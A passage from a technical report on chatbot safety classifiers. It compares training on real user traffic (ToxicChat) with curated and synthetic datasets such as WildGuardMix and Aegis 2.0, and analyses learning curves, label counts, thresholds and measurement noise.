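| WildGuardMix | 328 | 252 | 0.57 |
| ToxicChat | 309 | 65 | 0.83 |

Training on real traffic cut LR-Guard's false alarms by about two-thirds to three-quarters, though the classifier also caught slightly fewer toxic messages. This is a large improvement for an operator whose users are nearly all harmless. In 2023, RoBERTa had both low recall and low precision when trained on most of the older datasets. Curated data and larger models have since solved much of the recall problem.

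LR-Guard's training is elaborate, and simpler training gives a smaller gain. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) introduced ARBITER, the model LR-Guard learns from, in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. ARBITER writes one argument that a message is safe and another that it is unsafe, compares them, and gives a verdict. As a control, the team fine-tuned the same Llama model to write only the verdict and the words that justify it. The control scored 0.715 on ToxicChat after training on Aegis 2.0, 0.719 after WildGuardMix and 0.813 after ToxicChat. Training on in-domain data therefore gave a score 9 to 10 points higher than training on either of the other datasets.

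### Model size and training method

Researchers have trained models of many sizes on ToxicChat. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LEG, an encoder trained jointly to label a message and to mark the words that make it unsafe. Islam and Surdeanu also trained plain versions of the same encoder, DeBERTa, only to label messages. The table combines their results with those for ARBITER, LR-Guard and other models. The models in the last three rows learned from mixtures of ToxicChat and curated data.

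| Model | Parameters | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| LEG-xs | 22 million | 0.578 |
| LEG-base | 86 million | 0.687 |
| LEG-large | 304 million | 0.786 |
| Plain DeBERTa-base | 86 million | 0.766 |
| Plain DeBERTa-large | 304 million | 0.745 |
| ToxicChat-T5-Large | 770 million | 0.822 |
| ARBITER, Llama | 3 billion | 0.788 |
| ARBITER, Llama | 8 billion | 0.823 |
| ARBITER, Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.837 |
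| Llama, verdict and evidence only | 8 billion | 0.813 |
| LR-Guard | 8 billion | 0.837 |
| GuardReasoner (mixture) | 1, 3 and 8 billion | 0.713, 0.741 and 0.748 |
| CoLaGuard (mixture) | 3 and 8 billion | 0.753 and 0.753 |
| LatentGuard (mixture) | 1, 3 and 8 billion | 0.765, 0.790 and 0.812 |

Within the LEG family, size seems to matter a lot, with each step up adding about ten points. Among the plain encoders, though, the larger one did slightly worse. Plain DeBERTa-base beat LEG-base by eight points with the same number of parameters. The second task apparently lowered the smaller encoder's score, at least at the default threshold.

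Much of LEG-base's deficit came from its default threshold. It caught 89.5% of toxic messages, but only 54% of the messages it flagged were toxic. When Islam and Surdeanu chose a threshold on separate development data, its F1 rose to 0.75. They report that tuning the threshold helped nearly every version of LEG, so the ten-point steps may partly reflect how well the default threshold suited each size.

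LMSYS trained ToxicChat-T5-Large in January 2024, and it still nearly matches models ten times its size. Its precision is 0.798, its recall 0.848 and its AUPRC 0.885. Its F1 is about the same as ARBITER's with Llama and one point higher than the Llama model that writes only a verdict and evidence, a difference small enough that it could be noise. Among the models in the table trained only on ToxicChat, those with up to about 300 million parameters reach F1 scores in the high 0.70s at best. Those with 770 million or more reach 0.79 to 0.84, with little improvement as size increases further.

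The smaller model is also much faster. ToxicChat-T5-Large takes about 32 milliseconds per message on an H100 graphics processor, while ARBITER takes nearly ten seconds when it handles messages one at a time. LR-Guard cuts that to half a second by replacing the written arguments with internal representations.

How developers train a model can matter more than its size. In one test, Islam and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama write free-form reasoning before its verdict. With the standard training objective, which averages the error over every word of the output, F1 on ToxicChat was 0.526. With the same model, messages and labels, F1 rose to 0.833 when they gave the label more weight by averaging the error separately for the reasoning, the label and the other parts. The standard objective can give the label too little weight when the output is long, so an operator who gets a poor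 result from in-domain data should check the training method before paying for more labels.

### Style, policy or prevalence?

A classifier can learn from ToxicChat's training half that unsafe messages are rare, and so flag fewer messages. It can also learn what this team of annotators counted as toxic. Or it can learn what ordinary chatbot requests look like, so that it no longer flags a violent film script or a blunt question. An operator needs a large set of real messages to teach a classifier only some of these things.

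The HSTA dataset is evidence that prevalence doesn't fully explain the effect of training on ToxicChat. Only 7% of HSTA's tweets are hateful, almost the same as the share of toxic messages in ToxicChat, but training on HSTA gave an F1 of 0.186. If prevalence were the whole explanation, HSTA should have worked nearly as well as ToxicChat. Training on ToxicChat would also leave the ranking of messages unchanged, so raising the threshold on a classifier trained on curated data would achieve the same result.

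ARBITER's results are stronger evidence. The version trained on Aegis 2.0 caught 282 of the 362 toxic messages and flagged 141 harmless ones. The version trained on ToxicChat caught 327 and flagged 107 harmless ones. Lowering a classifier's threshold can catch more toxic messages but can't reduce false alarms, so the ToxicChat version must have been better at ranking toxic messages above harmless ones.

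LR-Guard is a less clear case because its recall hardly changed. To match the ToxicChat version's results, a higher threshold on the Aegis version would have to remove 147 flags, only three of them (2%) on toxic messages. A random sample of the test half would be 7% toxic, and a classifier with any skill at ranking would be unlikely to flag a group of messages less toxic than that. For the WildGuardMix version, the threshold would have to remove 206 flags, 19 of them (9%) on toxic messages. This is more plausible, so a better threshold might account for much of the gain over WildGuardMix.

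Other work confirms that training changes how classifiers rank messages, not just their thresholds. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares small trained classifiers with a prompted 8-billion-parameter model. It measures ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random unsafe message scores above a random safe one, which does not depend on how common unsafe messages are. On messages from the source of their training data, three of the four trained classifiers ranked messages better than the prompted model, by 0.034 to 0.065. On three other datasets with safety labels, they ranked messages worse, by 0.026 to 0.343. On ToxicChat the gap was smaller, and its size depended on how the researchers counted the larger model's unparseable answers.

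That leaves policy and style. If the classifier mainly learns the labelling policy from real messages, a model that can read instructions should gain a lot from a written description of that policy. Existing curated prompts would also become good training data once someone relabelled them under the new policy. If the classifier mainly learns the style of real messages, a written policy should help little, and real messages from another service should help even if they were labelled under different rules.

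Inan and colleagues measured how much a written policy contributes, though on a different dataset. They tested Llama Guard on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.837 with Meta's policy in the input and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories instead. Adding fuller descriptions and two to four examples for each category raised it to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own moderation service. Most of the improvement came from this last step, but the examples may not account for all of it because the descriptions changed too.

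Llama Guard reached an AUPRC of only 0.626 on ToxicChat with a short description of ToxicChat's policy in its input. Inan and colleagues do not report a score without the description, so its effect on ToxicChat is unknown. ToxicChat-T5-Large, a model about a ninth of Llama Guard's size that was trained on labelled messages, reached 0.885. The two scores may come from different label versions or subsets, but that would explain only part of such a large gap. Inan and colleagues also trained Llama Guard further on ToxicChat, using several training-set sizes, and this improved its performance.

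This does not rule out that training mainly teaches the labeling policy, because a short description omits much of how annotators decide. Lin and colleagues settled conflicting labels by discussion, and only the labels record what they decided. Llama Guard is also an early model that may follow an unfamiliar policy poorly. Policy can matter a great deal on ToxicChat, where Qwen3Guard gained 14 points just by switching from strict to loose mode.

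*TWGuard* (2026) provides evidence that style matters. It describes a guard model fine-tuned on real-world data from Taiwan. The model's F1 on ToxicChat was 0.645, compared with a published 0.538 for its base model, even though the Taiwanese data and ToxicChat are in different languages. The researchers suggest that both datasets contain the informal wording, unclear intentions and jailbreak-like expressions found in real use. But they did not train a second model on the same amount of invented Taiwanese data, and they took the baseline score from another paper. The extra training may simply have shifted the model's threshold in a way that suits ToxicChat.

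Annotators could apply the Aegis policy to the roughly 150 to 190 extra false alarms from LR-Guard's curated versions to help determine whether different rules or unfamiliar style caused them. If they judged the messages unsafe, the classifier would have labeled them correctly under that policy, and only the rules would differ. If they judged them harmless, unfamiliar style would be the more likely cause.

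To settle the matter more directly, researchers could label the Aegis prompts under ToxicChat's policy and the ToxicChat messages under Aegis's policy, train a model on each set, and test both models on ToxicChat's original labels after resetting their thresholds. If the model trained on the relabelled Aegis prompts did well, an operator could get most of the benefit by relabelling public data, without collecting users' messages for training.

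## How does accuracy grow with the number of labelled messages?

A learning curve shows a classifier's test score after training on different numbers of labelled examples. In two published curves on ToxicChat, a classifier with a good starting point needed only about 1,000 labelled messages, a fifth of the training set, to match a less well-prepared one trained on the whole set. About 77 of those 1,000 messages are toxic. Most curves on curated data flatten after a few thousand examples, but curated data has a much higher share of unsafe examples than real traffic.

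### The curves on ToxicChat

Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard and Llama 2, the general-purpose model they had built it from, on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ToxicChat's training data. Llama Guard performed about as well with 20% of the messages as Llama 2 did with all of them, and it did better when both had the same number.

Llama Guard had this advantage because it had already learned from about 10,500 curated prompts with responses, which Meta's red team had labelled under Meta's policy. In this experiment, those examples replaced roughly 4,000 real messages. The ratio would be different for another model or service, but a team that starts from an existing guard model can expect to need fewer labels of its own.

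Xie and colleagues tried GradSafe-Adapt, a method that takes less computation to train. It takes the gradient similarities that their untrained detector, GradSafe-Zero, averages, and uses them as inputs to a logistic regression, a simple model that learns one weight for each input. There are about 200,000 inputs, one for each row or column of Llama 2's weight matrices that the researchers had selected using the four example prompts. With 20% of the training half, GradSafe-Adapt performed about as well as Llama Guard fine-tuned on 100%. With the whole training half, its AUPRC was 0.816.

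Much of this efficiency comes from how well the detector works before training. GradSafe-Zero scores 0.755 without any labels, compared with 0.626 for Llama Guard, and the 5,000 labelled messages added only six points. When Xie and colleagues removed the step that singles out the useful gradients, the untrained version scored 0.633, and training raised it to 0.731. This weaker detector gained more from the labels, about ten points, but still scored lower than GradSafe-Zero did without any.

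The two papers show the intermediate scores only as points on a graph, so the comparisons between classifiers are more reliable than the exact shape of the curves. The graphs still allow a rough estimate of Llama Guard's total gain. GradSafe-Adapt scored 0.755 with no labels and 0.816 with all of them, so its score with a fifth of the data was presumably somewhere in between. Llama Guard performed about as well with the whole training half, so training probably added 13 to 19 points to its starting score of 0.626.

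These comparisons are approximate. Xie and colleagues ran their experiment once and copied the curves for Llama Guard and Llama 2 from the earlier paper. The two teams' scores for the untrained Llama Guard differ by about one point, so their test conditions were probably not identical.

Training on ToxicChat's training half can produce a higher score than GradSafe-Adapt's final one. ToxicChat-T5-Large, which also learned from ToxicChat, has an AUPRC of 0.885, seven points higher. Different label versions may explain part of the gap, but GradSafe-Adapt is also limited because it uses logistic regression on fixed inputs. Its curve can flatten even when more labels would help a more flexible model.

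Papers on the stronger classifiers of 2026 report final scores on ToxicChat, but not how those scores changed with the number of labelled messages. Islam and colleagues, for example, report LR-Guard's score only after training on the whole training half of the dataset, so their results do not show whether 1,000 messages would have been enough.

Thumbtack, an American marketplace for home services, has also trained a model on its own traffic, though its messages are between customers and tradespeople rather than with a chatbot. Raghavan and Demsyn-Jones report in *Thumbtack Powering Safe, Smart Home Services on Databricks with GenAI* that fine-tuning a language model on the company's labelled data raised precision 3.7-fold and recall 1.5-fold. They don't give the number of labels or the actual scores. The labels may account for only part of the improvement, because the system's design also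 changed: an older type of neural network now filters out the obviously good messages, and the language model judges only the remaining 20%.

### Why the number of unsafe messages matters most

The percentages in these experiments correspond to small numbers of toxic messages. The table gives the average contents of a random sample from ToxicChat's training half.

| Share of training half | Messages | Toxic messages | Jailbreaks | Equivalent balanced set |
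|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 508 | 38 | 11 | 142 |
| 20% | 1,016 | 77 | 23 | 284 |
| 50% | 2,541 | 192 | 57 | 710 |
| 100% | 5,082 | 384 | 113 | 1,420 |

The last column comes from a simplified model of learning. Suppose a classifier represents each message as a list of numbers and draws its boundary between the average toxic message and the average harmless one. If both kinds of message vary equally, the squared error in the estimated difference between the two averages is proportional to

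1 / (number of toxic messages) + 1 / (number of harmless messages)

For 38 toxic and 470 harmless messages, this is about 0.028. Doubling the number of harmless messages reduces it by only 4%, while doubling the number of toxic ones reduces it by 46%. The last column shows the size of a half-toxic set that would give the same error. For the whole training half of ToxicChat, that size is about 1,420 messages.

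Toxic messages also vary widely. A type of abuse that makes up one in 20 toxic messages would appear only about twice in a 10% sample, which is hardly enough to learn from. By chance, a random 10% sample can also easily contain as few as 27 toxic messages or as many as 49.

An operator should therefore not use ToxicChat's total number of labelled messages as a target. On a service where 1% of messages are unsafe, a random sample needs about 7,700 messages to include 77 unsafe ones, and about 38,000 to include as many unsafe ones as ToxicChat's whole training half.

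Harmless messages still matter, because some of them are hard to classify, and training on ToxicChat helped LR-Guard mainly by removing false alarms. The version trained on Aegis 2.0 wrongly flagged 4.4% of harmless messages. At that rate, a 10% sample of the training half would contain only about 21 harmless messages that such a classifier gets wrong. It would already classify the other 450 or so correctly, so training on them would mostly reinforce what it already does. Toxic messages and hard-to-classify harmless ones are both scarce, so a random sample of real traffic has to be large to include many of either.

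### How much of a curve is noise

ToxicChat's test half is also short of toxic messages, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a learning curve on it. For a classifier that catches 70% of the 362 toxic messages, the standard error of recall is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 362) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points. F1 has a standard error of about 1.9 points for a classifier with a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.75. AUPRC depends on the same 362 messages, so its error is probably of similar size.

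Points on the same curve are somewhat easier to compare than these figures suggest, because every version of the classifier is tested on the same messages. The uncertainty in the difference between two versions' recalls depends on how often their verdicts differ. If they differ on 36 of the toxic messages, the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points. A rise of one or two points between 20% and 50% of the data, or a small fall, could still be chance.

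A second source of noise is the choice of training messages. Two random samples of 500 messages will contain different toxic ones, and the classifiers trained on them will score differently. Repeating the training on several samples would show how large this effect is, but Xie and colleagues did only one run.

### Curves on curated data

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, did repeat their training in this way, though on curated data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to write some reasoning and then a verdict, using examples from WildGuardMix with reasoning written by a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. For each training size, they drew four random samples and trained a separate model on each. The table shows the average F1 over nine tests, five of prompts and four of chatbot answers.

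| Training examples | Average F1 | Standard deviation across samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.774 | – |
| 500 | 0.746 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.003 |
| 2,500 | 0.828 | 0.004 |
| 5,000 | 0.840 | 0.005 |
| Full training set | 0.841 | – |

The curve is flat after 5,000 of WildGuardMix's roughly 92,000 examples. Training on 1,000 examples closed 9% of the gap, 2,500 closed 81% and 5,000 closed 99%. With 500 examples, the model did worse than before any training.

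That poor result is probably due more to the amount of training than to the number of examples. Elsewhere in the paper, Sreedhar and colleagues list an average F1 of 0.828 for a model trained on 500 examples, eight points higher than in the table. The higher score appears to come from an experiment that went through the same 500 examples 50 times instead of the usual five. The model's weights are updated once every 32 examples, so five passes through 500 examples make only about 80 updates. Fifty passes make about 780, the same as five passes through 5,000 examples.

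With about 780 training updates in each case, 500 examples gave 0.828 and 5,000 gave 0.842. Ten times as many labels added only 1.4 points, and most of the apparent benefit of more data came from more training. A team that measures its own learning curve will overestimate how many labels it needs unless it trains each model until the model stops improving.

The number of updates a model needs depends on how far each one moves the weights. LR-Guard learned from ToxicChat in at most about 60 updates, with a learning rate 200 times NVIDIA's. The two teams trained different sets of weights, so their learning rates are not directly comparable, but the number of updates and the learning rate both affect how well a model uses a small dataset.

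### A few dozen examples

*Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues, 2024) reports results with far fewer examples. Its method trains a simple linear classifier on the internal numbers that a language model produces partway through processing a message. With Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a very small model, the classifier beat GPT-4o after 15 examples. With two versions of Llama Guard 3, it needed 55 examples to do so. The best scores, with up to 3,000 training examples, were 0.95 to 0.96.

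However, the test was unusually easy because all the unsafe examples came from SALAD, a curated collection of harmful prompts, and all the safe ones came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the log of real conversations. A classifier could therefore do well by learning to tell the two sources apart, without recognising harm. Curated harmful prompts tend to be short, direct requests, whereas real messages include pasted code, greetings and half-finished questions. On a live service, harmful and harmless messages come from the same users, so a classifier can't rely on differences between sources.

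Sawtell and colleagues also used balanced data and a weighted F1 that averages over safe and unsafe messages. Fifteen balanced examples include seven or eight unsafe ones, about as many as 100 random ToxicChat messages would. Fifty-five balanced examples include about as many unsafe ones as 360 random messages. The experiment is good evidence that language models already represent much of the information a classifier needs, which agrees with GradSafe's results, but it isn't evidence that 15 labels are enough for a chatbot.

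### Small models trained from scratch on a policy

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports learning curves for 400-million-parameter models trained on Aegis 2.0. These models performed at chance level before training. The researchers tested an encoder and a decoder, the type of model that generates text, and either trained all the weights or used LoRA. The table shows average balanced accuracy, in percent, on messages from the same dataset.

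| Model and training | 4,000 examples | 8,000 | 12,000 | 29,095 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, all weights | 81.1 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 84.6 |
| Encoder, LoRA | 79.6 | 80.8 | 80.5 | 82.6 |
| Decoder with classification head, all weights | 73.7 | 76.6 | 78.0 | 80.8 |
| Decoder writing a verdict, LoRA | 75.6 | 76.1 | 76.8 | 78.7 |
| Decoder writing a verdict and a reason, LoRA | 77.8 | 80.3 | 80.4 | 82.7 |

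Most of the improvement came from the first 4,000 examples, which raised the fully trained encoder's score from about 51.5% to 81.1%, or 89% of its total gain. Unlike NVIDIA's much larger model, these models were all still improving at the end. Each scored about two to three points higher after 29,095 examples than after 12,000.

Each row shows the same training runs at four points, not four separately trained models. At 4,000 examples, the model had seen each example once and made 250 updates. The researchers estimate that the models need about 750 updates to settle, which they reach at 12,000 examples. A model trained repeatedly on the first 4,000 examples would probably have scored higher, so these curves, like NVIDIA's, may exaggerate the value of more labels.

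Accuracy also varied a great deal between runs. For the LoRA decoder that writes only a verdict, the standard deviation across 15 runs was 6.2 points at 8,000 examples. A team that trained this decoder only once at each dataset size could easily see accuracy fall as they added data.

Changes to the training method sometimes improved accuracy as much as thousands of extra labels did. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter raised the LoRA encoder's final score by 1.9 points, nearly as much as adding 17,000 examples to the first 12,000. Training the decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict helped even more. It scored 80.3% after 8,000 examples, while the verdict-only version reached 78.7% after 29,095, or 80.4% with a better learning rate. A language model wrote the reasons from the existing human labels, so they required no further annotation.

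Explanations had a less clear effect in *THINKGUARD* (2025). Wen, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, with and without written critiques, on 3,000 to 15,000 examples from BeaverTails, a curated set of prompts and answers. They conclude that critiques help the model make better use of additional data, especially beyond 9,000 examples. But with 15,000 examples, the model trained on labels alone had the higher F1, 0.837 against 0.823. The model trained with critiques led by only one point on macro F1, which here gives rare and common types of harm equal weight.

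### Why curated curves do not transfer to real traffic

The most obvious difference is the share of unsafe examples. In the Aegis 2.0 training data, 59% of the prompts are unsafe, so the first 4,000 contain about 2,400 unsafe ones, six times as many as ToxicChat's whole training half. At ToxicChat's rate, an operator would have to label more than 31,000 random messages to find that many. Even the smallest training set in that study therefore has more unsafe examples than most work on real traffic has used.

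The curve also depends on which messages the classifier is tested on. Sreedhar and colleagues report separate scores for each test, and as they add WildGuardMix training data, scores on WildGuardMix prompts change differently from scores on ToxicChat prompts.

| WildGuardMix training examples | F1 on WildGuardMix prompts | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.852 | 0.732 |
| 5,000 | 0.869 | 0.750 |
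| Full training set | 0.882 | 0.725 |

More curated data kept improving the score on curated prompts but made no clear difference on ToxicChat. The three ToxicChat scores are within 2.5 points of each other, which is about what chance could produce. The same was true of Aegis 2.0, where 5,000 examples gave 0.749 on ToxicChat and the full training set gave 0.742. By contrast, in-domain training on only about 5,000 messages lifted the 8-billion-parameter models of Islam and colleagues by 9 to 14 points over curated training. An operator who already has a few thousand curated examples therefore has little to gain on real traffic by adding more of them.

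Wen and colleagues found a larger improvement on ToxicChat from curated data, but much of it looks like a change of threshold. Training Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails labels raised its F1 on ToxicChat from 0.434 to 0.560. Its AUPRC rose only from 0.556 to 0.591, so the model became only slightly better at ranking toxic messages above harmless ones. With critiques, AUPRC reached 0.653, a real improvement in ranking but still well below the 0.816 that GradSafe-Adapt reached with a third as many examples, all of them from ToxicChat.

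How accuracy grows also depends on what the model can do before training. NVIDIA's model could already judge safety fairly well and mainly had to learn a new policy and output format, while the 400-million-parameter models had to learn the whole task. A modern guard model on a new deployment is more like NVIDIA's, which suggests that its accuracy will level off early. It may still need many messages to learn about a rare type of harm that its earlier training did not cover.

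### Predicting the rest of the curve

A team that has labelled a few hundred messages will want to know what the next thousand would bring. Learning curves often follow a power law, in which the remaining shortfall shrinks by a constant factor each time the amount of data doubles:

S(n) = S∞ − a × n^(−b)

Here S(n) is the score after n labelled messages, S∞ is the ceiling the score approaches, a sets the size of the shortfall, and b sets how fast it shrinks. The formula has three unknowns, so three measured points are enough to solve for them.

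The calculation is simple if each training set is twice the size of the last. Suppose a classifier has an F1 of 0.65 with 500 messages, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.73 with 2,000. The first doubling added five points and the second added three, a ratio of 0.6. If that ratio holds, the next doubling would add 1.8 points and the one after it 1.1. All future doublings together would add 3 × 0.6 / (1 − 0.6) = 4.5 points, so the ceiling would be about 0.775. The team can then decide whether 1.8 points are worth another 2,000 labels.

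A one-point error in the middle score can greatly change this forecast. If that score had been 0.71, the gains would be six points and two, and the ceiling would be 0.74. If it had been 0.69, both gains would be four points, and the formula would predict four more for every doubling, with no ceiling. The standard error of F1 on ToxicChat's test half is larger than one point.

NVIDIA's results show the same problem with real numbers. Fitting the formula to the scores at 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples gives a forecast of 0.867 for 5,000 examples, but the actual score was 0.840. At about 40,000 examples, the fitted curve rises above 1, the highest possible F1. The score at 500 was probably too low because that model was trained for so few updates, which made the later gains seem to speed up. Fitting the formula to the scores at 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 examples works much better, predicting a ceiling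 of 0.848, close to the 0.841 reached with the full training set. But by 5,000 examples the scores had almost stopped rising, so the team no longer needed a forecast.

Three points can therefore help a team decide on its next batch of labels, but they predict the ceiling poorly. Averaging over several random samples at each size and training every model until it stops improving both make the points more reliable. If the share of unsafe messages differs between batches, the team should plot the score against the number of unsafe messages instead of the total.

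A small test set still makes the measured accuracy imprecise. To measure a recall of 70% with a standard error of one percentage point, a team needs about 2,100 unsafe test messages. At ToxicChat's rate of unsafe messages, that means labelling nearly 30,000 random messages for the test alone, about six times the number in the whole training half.

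## Can a small share of real messages in a synthetic training set do the job?

Real messages are expensive to label, so developers often train on synthetic prompts and add a few real ones. In one such dataset, WildGuardMix, real messages make up 2.2% of the training data. Leaving them out lowers a classifier's F1 on ToxicChat from 0.708 to 0.605. Models of similar size trained on ToxicChat score 0.81 to 0.84. Including the real messages therefore closes a little under half of the gap between a classifier trained without them and one trained on ToxicChat, although this estimate combines results from different models and different sets of test messages.

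### What WildGuardMix contains

WildGuardMix is mostly synthetic. Language models wrote about 87% of the 86,759 training items that Rao and colleagues assembled, and another 11% are prompts that annotators wrote for earlier safety datasets. Only 1,888 items, about 2%, come from real users. These are from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and half are harmful. In one harmful message, a user asks the chatbot to complete a checklist that includes a van, a mattress and a date-rape drug. In a harmless one, a user asks about a file used in PyTorch, a programming library.

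OpenAI's moderation service labeled these real messages, and Rao and colleagues considered it unnecessary to have people check those labels. They did have people check 500 of the labels that GPT-4 gave to synthetic items, and the reviewers agreed with GPT-4 on whether the prompt was harmful in 92% of cases.

The synthetic messages also drew on real traffic. To write jailbreaks, the team searched the two logs for harmful messages and had GPT-4 list the tricks users tried. A language model then combined two to seven of these tricks with each invented request. A classifier trained without the 1,888 real messages therefore still learns from users' jailbreak methods, though not from their ordinary messages.

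### The effect of removing the real messages

Rao and colleagues retrained their classifier, WildGuard, leaving out one part of the training data each time. The table shows F1 on five public sets of prompts and on WildGuardMix's own test set. HarmBench is a set of 239 harmful prompts.

| Part left out | ToxicChat | OpenAI's set | Aegis | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | Average of the five | WildGuardMix test |
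|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.708 | 0.721 | 0.894 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.861 | 0.889 |
| Real messages | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.902 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.839 | 0.887 |
| Synthetic jailbreaks | 0.711 | 0.753 | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.867 | 0.846 | 0.844 |
| Synthetic direct requests | 0.753 | 0.735 | 0.906 | 0.995 | 0.793 | 0.836 | 0.898 |
| Annotator-written prompts | 0.715 | 0.711 | 0.794 | 0.964 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.868 |

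Without the real messages, the average score over the five public sets falls by 2.2 points. Almost all of that drop comes from ToxicChat, where the score falls by 10.3 points, which lowers the five-set average by 2.06. The changes on the other four sets nearly cancel out, and the score on WildGuardMix's own test barely changes. A developer who tested only on curated prompts would therefore miss the benefit of the real messages.

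Chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop on ToxicChat, although each row comes from a single comparison and Rao and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds. They trained ten classifiers with the real messages: the full model, the three other versions in the table, one version on each of five other base models, and one version for prompts alone. All ten score between 0.708 and 0.753 on ToxicChat. When Islam and colleagues trained LR-Guard on WildGuardMix with three seeds, its ToxicChat score had a standard deviation of only about one point.

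The team published no precision or recall for these versions, so it is uncertain which kind of error increased. LR-Guard caught about 90% of toxic messages after training on WildGuardMix. If WildGuard caught the same share with and without the real messages, its scores imply that false alarms rose from about 230 to 390 among the 2,491 harmless messages in the test. If false alarms instead stayed at 230, its recall must have fallen from 90% to about 71%. The first explanation fits LR-Guard's results better, because in-domain training mainly removed false alarms there.

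Another result in the table supports this explanation. Removing the synthetic direct requests, more than 30,000 items, raised the ToxicChat score to 0.753. Many of these requests are blunt descriptions of harm, and training on them may make a classifier too likely to flag real users' messages. The real messages may help partly by counteracting this effect.

Such an offsetting effect could also explain why the Llama model that Sreedhar and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix did no better on ToxicChat with the full set than with 500 random examples. Those 500 would include only about 11 real messages. The full set adds about 1,877 more, along with tens of thousands of synthetic items. However, this model was already fairly good before training, so it may have needed real examples less than WildGuard did.

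The WildGuard experiment compares only two amounts of real data, zero messages and 1,888, so it cannot show whether 200 would have been enough or whether 5,000 would have helped more. Rao and colleagues say that their real sample is too small to cover every situation in actual use.

### What the machine-made labels could teach

The moderation service that labelled the real messages has an F1 of only 0.254 on ToxicChat in Rao and colleagues' own tests, and it misses most toxic messages. But Xie and colleagues' figures imply that about 80% of the ToxicChat messages it flags are toxic, so its labels may still help train a better classifier.

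The service's "harmless" labels are also mostly right, because most messages are harmless. It leaves about 5,000 of ToxicChat's test messages unflagged, and only about 310 of these, or 6%, are toxic. If it performs equally well on LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, about 755 of 944 flagged messages and 885 of 944 unflagged ones would have the correct label, an overall accuracy of 87%. Taking equal numbers of flagged and unflagged messages avoids most of the errors that the service's low recall would cause, because the toxic messages it misses are a small share of the unflagged ones.

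The flagged messages are still a biased sample, because they are mostly toxic messages that the service easily detects, with few examples of the subtler kinds it misses. WildGuard probably learned to recognise those subtler kinds from its synthetic and annotator-written data. It could learn from the real messages what ordinary requests and openly toxic ones look like when users write them.

Removing only the harmful half or only the harmless half of the real messages would show which half matters more. If the harmless half gave most of the benefit, operators could improve a classifier with very little labelling. If they marked a random sample of ToxicChat's messages as harmless without reading them, about 93% of the labels would be correct.

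### Overlap with the test data

The gain on ToxicChat may depend on where the real messages came from. Zi Lin and colleagues collected ToxicChat from the Vicuna demo, which LMSYS-Chat-1M also covers. For about twelve days in April 2023, both datasets took messages from the same visitors to the same page, so some messages could be in both. Lin also worked on LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Exact copies are probably too rare to matter. If all 1,888 real messages were a random sample of the million conversations that Zheng and colleagues released, and those million included every message in ToxicChat's test half, the sample and the test half would share about 10 messages on average (1,888 × 5,083 / 1,000,000). But the drop in F1 corresponds to roughly 160 extra false alarms or 70 extra misses.

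Near-copies of popular jailbreaks may be more common, but the ToxicChat test messages that Rao and colleagues used include only 91 jailbreaks. WildGuard's training set also contains tens of thousands of synthetic jailbreaks. When WildGuard was trained without the real messages, its F1 on the jailbreak part of WildGuardMix's test fell by less than one point.

The general resemblance between LMSYS-Chat-1M and ToxicChat is a bigger concern. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* reports that people in LMSYS-Chat-1M tend to send adversarial and explicit prompts early in a conversation. ToxicChat contains only first messages, from much the same users, so it captures the same habit. WildChat's messages come from a different service, but no published version of WildGuard uses only WildChat or only LMSYS-Chat-1M.

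The other four public sets offer little evidence about real traffic elsewhere. OpenAI's set comes closest to being a second source of real traffic. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) classes it among datasets collected from real interactions. Removing WildGuardMix's real messages lowered F1 on this set by 2.3 points, but removing the synthetic jailbreaks raised it by 3.2, so the 2.3-point drop may be noise. The moderation service's labels also follow OpenAI's policy, which could explain a small benefit on OpenAI's own test.

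### Larger mixtures

Several newer classifiers learn from even larger mixtures. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained models on about 127,000 examples with written reasoning. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained further versions of those models on the same data, replacing the written reasoning with internal representations. RealGuard was previously called LatentGuard.

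The GuardReasoner data combines WildGuardMix with Aegis, BeaverTails and the training half of ToxicChat. ToxicChat makes up at most about 4% of it, because its training half has only 5,082 messages. High scores from models trained on this data are therefore evidence that a small in-domain share can work, but not that a classifier can work without in-domain data.

In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe Roblox Guard 1.0. The games company Roblox trained it on 384,233 examples, 45% of them newly generated and the rest from Aegis, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix. ToxicChat is not among the sources, and the team calls it an out-of-domain test. But the training data includes 48,783 prompts from WildGuardMix, exactly the number of WildGuardMix items without a chatbot answer. Those items include all 1,888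 real messages, so Roblox Guard almost certainly saw them too.

The table compares the models on the same 2,853 ToxicChat messages, using scores from the RealGuard paper.

| Classifier | Training examples | ToxicChat in training data? | Other real messages | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86,759 | No | 1,888 | 0.707 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 384,233 | No | 1,888 | 0.799 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | about 127,000 | Yes | From WildGuardMix | 0.786 |
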